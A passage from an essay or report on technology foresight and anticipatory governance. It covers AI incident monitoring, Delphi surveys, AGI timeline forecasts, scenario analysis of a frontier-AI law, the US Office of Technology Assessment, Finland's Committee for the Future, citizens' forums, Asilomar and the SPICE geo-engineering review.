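Incident monitoring starts from harm that has already happened. The OECD, which gathers press reports in its AI Incidents Monitor, distinguishes AI incidents, in which an AI system leads to harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards are more useful for foresight because the harm has not yet happened.

A count of press reports is hard to interpret. Suppose reports of fraud using AI double in a year when the number of people using AI triples. Reported fraud per user would have fallen by a third, but a chart of incidents would show a steep rise. Reports could also double because more newspapers had hired a technology correspondent.

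In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (November 2026), the Commission's ethics advisers and its chief scientific advisers jointly called for incident reporting and learning from "near misses". Companies have little reason to report near misses unless the law requires it, as it does for reactor operators.

### An observatory for AI in the nuclear sector

In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Aditi Verma and Elizabeth Williams propose an observatory that would record how people use AI throughout nuclear research, design, operation and regulation, before it causes harm. Engineers already use AI to design reactor cores and plan maintenance, and researchers are developing reactors that could run with few or no human operators. Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility, has built a chatbot, ChatOPG, with Microsoft. Staff and students also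 use generative AI to analyse data and summarise technical reports, but nobody has documented how much they rely on it.

Verma and Williams worry that decisions made now could contribute to accidents many years later. Before construction began at Fukushima, engineers chose the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators, and both choices made the 2011 accident worse. An engineer who fails to check an AI-written summary today could introduce an error that stays hidden for just as long.

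The observatory would begin with an annual survey of researchers, practitioners, regulators and students around the world, followed by interviews. Its staff would post the results on a public website, along with news of regulation and material for general readers. AI experts, nuclear experts and members of the public would then discuss benefits and risks in workshops. In the last workshops, they would try to agree on norms for using AI. Some uses will be commercial secrets, so Verma and Williams suggest a confidential review board could summarise trends without revealing individual projects.

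This plan could detect a dangerous practice much earlier than a monitor that relies on the press. But people who use AI carelessly have the least reason to fill in a survey about it. Verma and Williams also argue that the sector must require people to declare their use of AI, which would largely solve the problem. A regulator or an employer would have to impose that requirement, because researchers at two universities can't.

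### Delphi surveys

In a Delphi survey, experts answer a questionnaire several times. Between rounds, the organisers show them an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and the experts can revise their own. The anonymity stops a famous or senior panellist from swaying the others.

RAND, a US research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s to study nuclear war. In an experiment that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, RAND researchers asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to reduce US arms production by a set amount. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires the range had narrowed to between 167 and 360, but nobody could check whether the later estimates were more accurate.

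The organisers of a Policy Delphi try to find out where experts disagree about what governments should do, and why. The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, has used a Delphi panel to study the governance of AGI. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi on European AI governance in 2024, which they report in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, 29 different people in all. Only two of the first group and one of the second worked in industry.

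In the first round, participants rated statements about the future for probability and desirability. Eighteen of 22 thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and none considered this desirable. Most (86%) considered strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only six thought it likely. They also wanted new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance, but considered this less likely than desirable. Ojanen and colleagues call this difference the "desirability-probability gap".

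In the second round, the panel considered what would keep the EU's AI Act useful as the technology changes. The Act's drafters had tried to do this partly through a definition of AI not tied to particular techniques, and through supervised trials in regulatory sandboxes. The panel ranked enough money and staff for enforcement highest, with 84% calling it important, followed by powers to update the rules. Sandboxes came last at 50%. One respondent wrote that regulators need to be "very competent authorities that can both enforce and advise". Four in five respondents rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation.

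The respondents were a small and particular group. About one in seven of those invited took part, and around a quarter of the respondents in each round worked for the European Commission or Parliament. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that having so few industry experts may have increased support for formal regulation. They think this matters less for the finding on enforcement, because companies also want legal certainty. But a company can want clear rules without wanting a well-funded agency to enforce them. An earlier Delphi study of AI ethics by Bernd Stahl and colleagues (2023) found that formal regulation and citizens' juries were among the least popular measures, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of panel and questions.

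The study also departed from the usual Delphi method. The organisers told participants about the first round only in general terms, and seven of the 19 people in the second round were new, so the study is better read as two linked surveys. It shows what some European specialists wanted and expected in 2024, but not whether they would have changed their minds after seeing each other's reasons.

### How far AI forecasts diverge

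A quantitative forecast gives a date or a probability, which makes it easy to compare with what happens later. Forecasters of AI survey researchers, combine bets on prediction markets, or build models that extrapolate from trends in compute. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review published in April 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues found that forecasts from all these methods have moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They consider this agreement meaningful but warn that the methods share serious weaknesses. For example, few long-range forecasts have reached their date, so there is little evidence about which forecasters to trust.

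The wording of a question can change the answer by decades. In the large survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second question also depends on whether businesses adopt the machines, though that seems unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap. Sarma and colleagues report that even for a single definition, the way a question is framed can move the answer by ten to 15 years.

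Two forecasts of AI timelines from 2026 differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November.

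| Forecast | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI able to replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down by a substantial amount |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts asked in April and May 2026 | AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, assuming it comes this century |
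| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters asked in April and May 2026 | The same | Median of 2047, on the same assumption |

The dates refer to different milestones, so they do not conflict. An AI system could replace the best AI researchers and still be a poor lawyer or headteacher. Because the institute's question includes the word "every", a single occupation that is hard to automate would be enough to delay the milestone.

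This can't account for the whole difference. An AI system that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would also beat a very good professional in most office jobs. The AI Futures Project gives such a system roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the institute's median expert doesn't expect AI to beat professionals in the last of those jobs until 2050. To hold both views, someone would have to believe that such a system could take about 20 years to beat professionals in a few occupations. That is possible, but it is more likely that the two groups disagree about how fast AI is improving. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. It also published about six months after the institute's panel answered, and its own forecast dates had moved much earlier in that time.

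Sarma and colleagues advise governments to plan without waiting for these disagreements to end. They recommend using forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools" to decide which futures to prepare for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, because the consequences would be serious. Governments could prepare in the same way for AGI arriving within a few years.

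Sarma and colleagues also recommend choosing triggers in advance, so that officials know when to revisit their plans. Examples are AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. AI companies are in the best position to measure the second trigger but may not want to share the result, so they suggest that companies agree on a common way to measure how much of their own research AI is doing.

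A finance ministry can't pay to prepare for every plausible and serious scenario. It has to compare AI with pandemics, wars and floods, and that comparison will involve some judgement of likelihood, even if nobody writes it down.

### Building and using scenarios

A scenario is a worked-out account of one plausible future. To build a set of them, planners usually list the forces that could shape their problem, choose the ones that are both important and uncertain, and vary how those turn out.

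Sean Low describes one such exercise for solar geo-engineering in *Engineering Imaginaries* (2017). In 2015, a project called Solar Radiation Management: Foresight for Governance brought together 15 scholars and practitioners already active in debates about governing the technology. They built alternative futures running to 2030, each with its own pressures for and against developing solar geo-engineering. They then designed governance systems to meet those pressures and judged each system's strengths and drawbacks across all the futures.

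The project compared ways to govern geo-engineering but did not forecast whether anyone would use it. Low hoped the project would make researchers notice how much their arguments depended on unstated assumptions about the future. The exercise was well designed for that purpose, but specialists in a small field tend to share assumptions. Farmers who depend on the monsoon might have imagined quite different futures and made different demands of any system of governance.

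The same approach works for AI on a small scale. The matrix below combines two uncertainties. One is whether AI able to replace leading AI researchers arrives by 2028 or only after 2040. The other is whether a few companies keep the strongest models to themselves or anyone can download models that are nearly as good.

| | A few companies keep the strongest models | Anyone can download models nearly as strong |
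|---|---|---|
| AI replaces leading researchers by 2028 | Fast and closed: AI does most of the research inside a few companies, which use new models themselves for months before selling them | Fast and open: each advance spreads around the world within months, along with versions from which users have removed the safeguards |
| AI replaces leading researchers only after 2040 | Slow and closed: a few large firms improve their products steadily, and regulators get to know them well | Slow and open: training becomes cheaper, and thousands of organisations build capable models of their own |

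Suppose a government is considering a law on frontier AI. Any developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of compute would have to pass an independent safety test before selling access to the model or publishing its weights.

In the slow and closed future, the law works much as its drafters intended. Regulators have few developers to supervise, and testers have years to improve their methods. The main danger is that established firms can afford the tests more easily than new competitors.

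In the fast and closed future, the law has a serious gap because it requires a test only before a company sells its model. By then, the model may already have spent months doing research inside the company with little supervision. The government would need to require a test before internal use as well.

This law would work least well in the fast and open future. A test could delay the first release of a dangerous model, but nobody could recall the weights after publication, and developers in other countries might ignore the requirement. The delay would still help if hospitals, banks and DNA suppliers used it to strengthen their defences. A government that expects this future should probably spend more on those defences than on the tests.

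In the slow and open future, the compute limit becomes outdated because developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute than the law specifies. The tests then cover a shrinking share of the risk. Ojanen and colleagues raise the same concern about regulating compute. The law would need a quick procedure for changing the limit.

Besides assessing the law, this comparison suggests two amendments and shows that one future needs a different kind of policy. Skilled, independent testers would be useful in all four futures, so the government could start hiring them before it settles the details. The European panel also preferred enforcement staff to clever drafting.

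The result also depends on the two uncertainties chosen. If the second had been whether the United States and China cooperate, the discussion would have turned to inspections and export controls, and downloadable models might not have come up. The grid also leaves out mixed cases, such as AI that transforms programming by 2028 but makes slow progress in medicine.

### AI as a forecasting tool

Foresight practitioners increasingly use AI in their work. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, draws on the views of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. They valued AI mainly for saving time on repetitive and laborious tasks. Many distrusted the quality of its output, partly because it includes invented facts. They also thought that models trained on existing knowledge would be poor at reasoning about a future that differs from the past.

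Results from forecasting contests in 2026 weaken that last objection. AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI system had won it before. Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs the contest, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. Their lead had been 20 points in spring 2025.

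These contests use questions that other people have written and that have clear answers within months. Foresight also requires deciding which questions to ask, often about events decades away, and contest scores are much weaker evidence of that ability. For example, a good forecasting bot could have estimated the chance that a mirror bacterium would be created by 2030, but only if someone had thought to ask.

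Relying on AI could also make foresight less diverse. If many governments use the same few models to scan the news and write scenarios, they may all overlook the same things. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, yet models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the review's first draft. Human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text, which reduces the risk of bias, but they would still find it hard to notice an argument that all three models had left out.

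### Nordmann's objection to speculation

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks much of this effort is misdirected. In *If and Then* (2007), a critique of ethical debates about nanotechnology, he described a common pattern of argument. Someone argues that a remote possibility, such as a device that reads thoughts, would threaten privacy if it existed, and concludes that society must act now. The conclusion drops the "if" and treats a speculation as an urgent problem. Nordmann objected that people have a limited amount of ethical concern, and that those who devote it to imaginary devices neglect technologies that are already changing lives.

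Respondents to the European panel disagreed about which AI risks matter most. Asked to choose up to three of the most prominent risks to democratic societies, 55% picked the concentration of power in AI companies, 41% picked bias and discrimination, and 23% picked the safety and security of advanced systems. Several wrote that near-term harm to society worried them more than human extinction.

Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that a ban on speculation would leave science without ethical guidance until it was too late. In her view, people should decide which questions matter most, and an unlikely event can matter a great deal. The history of AI gives her some support. In 2007, a machine that could write working software from a plain description would have seemed like idle speculation, but millions of people now use one. Nordmann's warning about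 the missing "if" is still useful, though, because readers can easily mistake a vivid scenario about 2027 for a prediction.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Other scholars object that foresight methods help to create the futures they describe. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie gave the best-known example in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), a study of financial models. In the 1970s traders in Chicago began using a new formula to price options, which give the right to buy or sell shares at an agreed price. Actual prices then moved closer to the formula, partly because so many traders were using it. The fit worsened after the stock market crash of 1987. Collingridge's electricity planners had a similar effect when they built power stations to meet demand they had forecast themselves.

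Forecasts of AGI could work the same way. If a government believes a rival will build AGI in two years, it may remove safety rules to get there first, and the race will bring the date closer. Ojanen and colleagues point out that leading AI companies often use talk of a race to resist regulation. They suspect this talk also contributes to the desirability-probability gap, because people come to see any strict rule as a way of losing. Their own survey could add to the effect, since an official who reads that experts consider global governance unlikely may decide it isn't worth attempting.

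Less obviously, scenarios can make the use of a technology seem normal. This may happen to 15 specialists who spend days working out how to govern solar geo-engineering, and to their readers. If the exercise never includes a future without the technology, rejecting it becomes harder to imagine.

### Four conceptions of the future

How strong these objections are depends on what people expect foresight to do. In *Four Approaches to Anticipatory Climate Governance*, Karlijn Muiderman and colleagues (2020) found four conceptions of the future in research on the subject. In the first, people try to identify probable futures to reduce risk. In the second, they explore plausible futures to prepare for uncertainty. In the third, they invite many groups to imagine plural futures and work towards the ones they want. In the fourth, researchers treat futures as performative and study how claims about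 the future affect politics in the present.

For anyone interested in probable futures, the best reply to Nordmann's objection about dropping the "if" is to state a probability and later check it against what happened. Someone who writes "a 5% chance by 2035" is still treating the event as uncertain. This method works well for questions that close within a few months, as on Metaculus, but much less well for AGI, because a forecaster can be wrong for 20 years before anyone is sure.

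People can use plausible futures without believing that any one of them will happen. The government testing its AI law learned that it should hire testers whichever future came about, so the time it spent on unlikely futures was not wasted. Nordmann could still object that such exercises use up officials' attention. A matrix that takes an afternoon is easy to defend against this objection, but a two-year programme needs to change some decisions to justify the attention it takes.

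Plural futures partly answer the worry that methods favour certain outcomes. If a small group of insiders chooses the uncertainties, other people should help choose them. The citizens' forum on nanotechnology in 2008 tried something like this, and Verma and Williams plan to include the public in their workshops. But a workshop only lets people describe the future they want, without giving them the power to bring it about. Companies that can spend billions on the future they prefer will have more influence over what happens.

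Researchers who study performative futures accept that forecasts have effects and try to expose those effects. They would ask who published a forecast of AGI, who paid for it and which policies it makes look unavoidable. Verma and Williams want their observatory to do this for nuclear power. They believe that a vision of plants without human safety staff is "almost certainly" driving the use of AI in the industry, even though operators have stopped some faults from becoming accidents by improvising. If the observatory drew attention to that vision, regulators and the public could decide whether they wanted such plants before engineers designed them.

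## Institutions that carry foresight into decisions

An observatory could warn a nuclear regulator that the industry is drifting towards plants without safety staff, and the regulator could file the warning and do nothing. Acting on foresight costs money this year, while any benefit goes to later officeholders. Nobody is likely to blame an official for ignoring a scenario that has not happened. More urgent work also gets in the way, as Fuerth saw in the White House.

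Suppose a scenario exercise persuades a government's planners that the government should start hiring AI testers now. No testers will be hired unless a minister asks for the money. Parliament could require the minister to state in writing, by a fixed date, whether the government will hire them. The minister could still refuse, but would have to give reasons that opponents could attack.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

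The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give it early notice of the good and bad effects of new technology. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, traces the original idea to worries about environmental damage, but argues that Congress mainly wanted technical advice independent of the executive branch. One supporter told the House that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by experts from the executive agencies.

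A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, set the office's policies. The office dedicated its *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), published after it had closed, to this board. Staff could begin a study only if a committee chair or the board requested it, or if the director proposed it after consulting the board. Staff reports set out options without recommending one. Federal agencies had to supply any information the office requested, and the board could subpoena witnesses and documents.

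Congress never had to respond to reports from the Office of Technology Assessment. The office relied on the interest of the committees, which had usually requested the reports and presumably wanted to read them. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), counts about 750 assessments, background papers and other products over the office's life, and reports that many readers found them balanced and authoritative. But according to *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, an article in The Scientist from the year the office closed, its reports only occasionally had a clear, identifiable impact.

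The most common complaint was that studies were slow. A study could take 18 months or more, partly because of rigorous peer review, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. Some reports stayed useful for years, which matters for a subject like energy. An 18-month study of a particular AI model would probably appear after the developer had replaced it.

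The office also made enemies in the 1980s, when its analysts doubted that President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality controls in 1984 but accused some of its staff of setting out to discredit the shield. The director asked three outside analysts to review the office's study, and they commended it. Heritage replied that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. The office's board had equal numbers from each party, but this did not settle the argument, perhaps because Democrats had controlled the House since the office opened.

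Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and set out to shrink the government, including Congress's own staff. The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $21 million a year. Ron Packard, who managed the bill that ended its funding, told the House that other agencies could do the same work, but conceded that the office "has done a good job". A proposal to cut 50 of its 190 jobs and move most of the office into the Congressional Research Service never became law. The office lost its funding despite its good work because no bill needed its approval and few members would soon notice its absence.

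Congress defunded the OTA but never repealed the law that created it, so it could revive the office by funding it and appointing a board. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, took over part of the role and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. The OTA's total of 750 products is far higher, though it includes memoranda and workshop proceedings, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. In 2019 the GAO opened a science and technology office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140.

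### Finland's Committee for the Future

Unlike the OTA, the Finnish parliament does its foresight work with a government that must reply to it. In the early 1990s, during a deep recession that followed the collapse of the Soviet bloc, parliament asked the government for a report on the country's long-term future once in every electoral term. In 1993 it set up a committee to answer these reports. The Finnish Parliament's page on the *Committee for the Future* lists 17 members and names the Prime Minister as the committee's counterpart in the cabinet.

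*Encouraging a longer time horizon* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020) draws on parliamentary documents and 14 interviews to explain how the exchange works. The government chooses a broad theme, such as an ageing population or the future of work, and publishes its report around the middle of the term. The committee hears dozens of experts, drafts parliament's answer and adds resolutions. Once the full parliament approves the resolutions, they become instructions on what the government should attend to. Each year the government reports what it has done about them. A resolution stays in force, even through an election, until the committee closes it, so a new cabinet inherits any that are still open.

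However, the resolutions are often vague and spread responsibility across several ministries, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone has carried them out and allows the government to reply vaguely. The committee also tends to finish its answer at the very end of the term, when parliament has little time to debate it.

The committee has mostly stayed away from legislation. Only one of the 82 formal statements it issued between 2000 and 2018 dealt with a bill. Its research budget is about €70,000 a year. Koskimaa and Raunio conclude that its position is secure partly because it threatens no one, whereas the OTA had angered supporters of a president's favourite weapons programme. *Resources are scant, but with the right tools we can tackle short-termism*, an essay from inside the committee, admits that some members of parliament consider the committee second tier and asks whether it duplicates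 work done elsewhere. Critics in Washington also complained that the OTA duplicated other bodies' work.

Most of the committee's influence is indirect. Four of the six prime ministers appointed between 2000 and the 2019 interviews had served on it, and one of them, Juha Sipilä, started policies on themes he had worked on there. But ambitious politicians sit on many committees, and Sipilä may have cared about those themes anyway.

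Hanretty and Koskimaa (2025), in *A More Future-Oriented Legislature?*, measured how serving on the committee affects what members say in parliament. They compared the same people before, during and after their service, which reduces the risk of crediting the committee with an interest members already had. Service added roughly one sentence about the future in every 300, or one extra sentence in ten speeches of 30 sentences each. The effect is real but small, and it is easier for members to talk about the future than to vote with it in mind.

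Finland also has a foresight unit in the Prime Minister's Office. SGI's *Sensemaking*, an international comparison, ranks Finland second in this area but finds no legal requirement there to analyse the long-term effects of a new law. Officials routinely assess the likely impact of bills, but they tend to write these assessments to help the bills pass.

### Social scientists inside laboratories

The Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University tried to influence decisions earlier, while scientists were still choosing what to study and how. It placed doctoral students in laboratories, and Guston's 2011 slides, *Anticipatory Governance*, use the term "midstream modulation" for their work. The midstream is the stage after a funder has paid for the research and before there is a product to regulate.

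Guston, who directed the centre, reports that the scientists became more aware of the choices they were making, changed some of their laboratory practice and stayed in contact with the visitors. In his clearest example, a team changed the focus of its research after a scenario workshop. The team was developing a table-top device to scan small samples of blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appear. In another project, centre staff joined five of a laboratory's regular meetings to discuss ethics. The researchers talked mostly about their treatment of experimental animals, many of them primates. They took the ethical questions seriously but were most interested in the ones they faced every day.

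This is encouraging but weak evidence. Guston doesn't report how many of the twenty laboratory studies led to a change, how large the changes were, or whether similar laboratories without a visitor also changed, which is possible because scientists often adjust their methods. The centre could have learned more by finding 40 willing laboratories, for example, sending visitors to a random half and having someone else compare the results. The reported changes also concern how scientists did their research, and none involved stopping a line of work because of what it might lead to.

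### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

The centre's test of public engagement, a 2008 forum on human enhancement, has better data. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, report that it lasted a month and had 74 participants at six sites, from New Hampshire to California. Participants discussed enhancements including brain implants and bionic eyes.

Participants first read a 61-page background document that outside experts had checked. They met at their own site for a weekend, then joined people from the other sites for nine two-hour online sessions, some with specialists in subjects such as brain implants and medical regulation. On a second weekend, each panel wrote recommendations that all its members could accept. The organisers paid each participant $500.

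All six panels doubted that existing regulation would be effective and wanted more public information. Five wanted fair access to enhancements, and five wanted funders to prioritise treating disease over enhancing healthy people. The organisers also surveyed participants before and after the forum. The table shows some results from Hamlett and colleagues and from a later analysis, Cobb's *Creating informed public opinion* (2011).

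| Participants who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks | 82% | 66% |
| Had no opinion on the balance of risks and benefits | 55% | 3% |
| Thought the benefits would exceed the risks | 23% | 46% |
| Thought the risks would exceed the benefits | 6% | 28% |
| Felt worried about these technologies | 65% | 80% |
| Felt hopeful about them | 98% | 98% |
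| Supported implants that send information from one brain to another | 31% | 11% |
| Supported implants that detect disease early | 89% | 89% |

When the survey included a "no opinion" option, most people chose it at first, but by the end of the forum they had split into optimists and pessimists. They had also become more selective, rejecting brain-to-brain links while still supporting implants that would detect an illness early. These findings, in rows two to four, differ from the first row, which suggests that the forum put people off enhancement.

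Cobb checked whether the groups had drifted towards what most of their members already believed, a known danger of group discussion. On risks and benefits, only one of the six panels moved that way, and the shift was not statistically significant. Participants' average score on six factual questions rose from 4.0 to 5.3, but their scores did not predict their opinions or whether those opinions changed.

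The results have some limitations. More than 350 people applied, the organisers chose 89, and at most 73 answered both surveys. There was no comparison group of people who only read the document, so it's unclear how much the discussion added. Only 9% of the panellists were Republicans, compared with 27% of the country.

Recruiters told participants that they would write recommendations for policymakers, but the forum had no formal or direct link to policymakers' decisions, according to *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a chapter on the event. A group of policymakers did receive the final report, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation. Hamlett and colleagues report changes in the participants but no changes in policy. They also found that participants left feeling more able to discuss such issues but less confident that their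 views could affect politics. In Denmark, where the method began, the parliament's Board of Technology ran these conferences and took the results to legislators and the press.

### Whether engagement comes too late

Critics say that public engagement usually happens after the important choices have been made, and that it can help justify decisions officials have already made. The American forum took place long before anyone could buy a brain-to-brain implant, but eight years after the government launched its national nanotechnology programme. Participants could have influenced rules for future products, but not the decision to invest in the field.

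The worry that forums give officials cover is harder to answer. Cobb notes the criticism that organisers decide who takes part and what they discuss. Officials can then choose which results to quote. A minister who wanted to spend more on enhancement could truthfully announce that 98% of the panellists were hopeful, and leave out their doubts about regulation. A forum would be harder to misuse in this way if the government named in advance a decision it had not yet made and promised a written answer to each recommendation.

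Supporters reply that the public brings out values that experts miss. Ravtosh Bal, who helped run the Atlanta site, found that participants worried that income, gender and race would limit access to treatment. But Bal takes this as evidence that the public shares a concern academics were already debating, so the experts had not missed it. The Arizona centre had planned a research theme on equity, dropped it when its grant came to less than half of what it had proposed, and later added a new version.

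A better defence is that the public can judge how much weight a value deserves. A specialist can estimate what an implant will cost, but has no special authority to decide whether taxpayers should fund cures before enhancements. Five panels answered that question clearly, and their answer would have been useful to an agency setting a research budget. Without such an agency, the forum was a good study of informed opinion but had little to do with governing.

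### What governments have for AI

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) compares the foresight methods used in national AI strategies. Expert panels appeared in 80% of the strategies, scenarios in 55%, and participatory workshops, which involve a wider group, in 35%. Few of these strategies seem to have followed the example of the 2008 forum.

The study has serious limits. The strategies it lists, from 20 countries, date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT, although it describes trends up to 2025. The researchers counted a method as present even if a document didn't name it but only seemed to use it. They also describe the connection between ethical goals and participatory methods as weak in one place and strong in another. Most importantly, they coded what governments wrote, which doesn't show whether any minister read the experts' advice before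 deciding. They cite earlier research in which technology foresight influenced research priorities in several European countries but had little effect on regulation. This is plausible, since a ministry can redirect a grant programme much more easily than pass a law.

AI institutes offer a more direct channel. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and in 2025 renamed them the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their staff test advanced models, sometimes before release, and can warn a government about an ability before the public has access to it. Both began by relying on voluntary agreements with companies. Under these agreements, an institute can report a danger but can't force the company to fix it or a minister to respond.

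Companies sometimes act on what the institutes find. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that outside testing can change a product, but much weaker evidence for foresight, because the flaws already existed and the company had every reason to fix them. Delaying a profitable model because of a danger that might appear in two years would be a harder test. Neither Azin and Zandhessami nor Perset and colleagues, in their survey of the OECD's work, trace a decision about AI back to a scenario or a horizon scan.

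The European Union has gone furthest in connecting warnings to legal power. Under Article 90 of its AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model, and it can also require safety measures or restrict the model's sale. But the Commission can also receive an alert and take no action. The Finnish arrangement suggests a simple addition to the Act, requiring the Commission to publish its response to every alert by a fixed date, leaving out commercial secrets.

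### Reaching private companies

The Arizona centre worked in a field that depended heavily on public money. The 2003 nanotechnology law required the large research centres funded by the National Science Foundation to address the effects of their work on society, which gave scientists a reason to cooperate. The company laboratories that build frontier AI have no such obligation. They can refuse a visiting social scientist, choose a sympathetic one, or ask for a confidentiality agreement and end the visit if the questions become awkward. The centre did have private partners, including Intel and the furniture maker Herman Miller, which helped to sponsor student design projects, but Guston doesn't describe any visits to their laboratories.

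A company might still welcome visitors for its own benefit, as the team with the diagnostic device seems to have done. The method could work well for choices that cost little to change, such as which groups of users to include in a test, but is least likely to work when a visitor's concerns threaten a launch date. The public also may not trust a voluntary scheme. Only 13% of the forum's participants had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in business to protect them from the risks of nanotechnology, and a month of discussion did not change that figure. By the end, 28% had that much confidence in the federal government.

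The US law that created the OTA still allows its congressional board to subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, and the law's wording does not limit that power to government bodies. On its face, a revived board could demand an AI company's test results without new legislation. But a subpoena can only obtain records that already exist, and the board would have to know roughly what to ask for. A social scientist in the laboratory can raise a question before anyone has designed the test. To place someone there that early, a government would probably have to make access a condition of something the company needs, such as a licence or a large public contract.

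## Reviews and pauses before research goes further

A funder can attach conditions to research, which gives it more control than a visitor to the laboratory has. A stage gate is a review that a project must pass before its next step may begin. A moratorium is an agreed suspension of an activity, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Both require someone to choose the condition and someone to judge whether the researchers have met it. Their effect depends largely on what happens to people who go ahead anyway.

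### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg held the experiment back. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

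In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with a few lawyers and some journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the suspension. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. Biologists could do the safest work on an ordinary bench, but riskier work needed sealed cabinets and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as those with the most dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976. Institutions that took NIH money had to set up committees to review experiments, and could lose their funding if they broke the rules. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s, as experiments continued without causing the feared harm.

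Asilomar, the usual model for a successful research pause, had unusual advantages. Few laboratories could do the work, most American ones depended on the same funder, and the suspension lasted only about seven months. The scientists also chose the agenda and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The federal guidelines didn't bind private companies, although most followed them. When Harvard University planned a high-containment laboratory in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called its own halt and asked a panel of residents to review the matter. The city then passed a law that also applied to companies.

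### The SPICE balloon

Britain's research councils tried a stage gate on SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a university project on solar geo-engineering that began in October 2010. Stilgoe describes it in *Experiment Earth*, drawing on three years of research among the scientists. He had also worked with the chair of the review panel, so he was close to the people he was studying.

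The engineers wanted to fly a helium balloon on a tether, pump water up a kilometre-long hose and spray it out as a mist. They would have used no more water than a child's paddling pool holds. The balloon would have stayed up for about five days while they watched how the hose moved in the wind. Almost nobody expected this to damage the environment. But the project's website showed a much larger balloon with a hose more than 20 kilometres long, spraying reflective particles. According to Stilgoe, campaigners and journalists worried more about the trial succeeding than about it going wrong.

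Two university ethics committees had raised no objection, one of them because the trial involved no animals or human subjects. The main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), wanted a broader review. Its panel met in June 2011 and applied five criteria, which Stilgoe sets out.

| Criterion | Panel's verdict | Work still to do |
|---|---|---|
| The team has identified and managed the risks, and they are acceptable | Pass | None |
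| The trial complies with relevant regulations | Pass | None |
| The team communicates the nature and purpose of the project clearly | Pass pending | A communications strategy, a commitment to two-way discussion, and prepared answers to "sticky questions" |
| The team has described possible applications and effects, and has a way to keep reviewing them | Pass pending | More on the steps and questions before the trial could go ahead; a review of the risks, uncertainties and ethics of solar geo-engineering |
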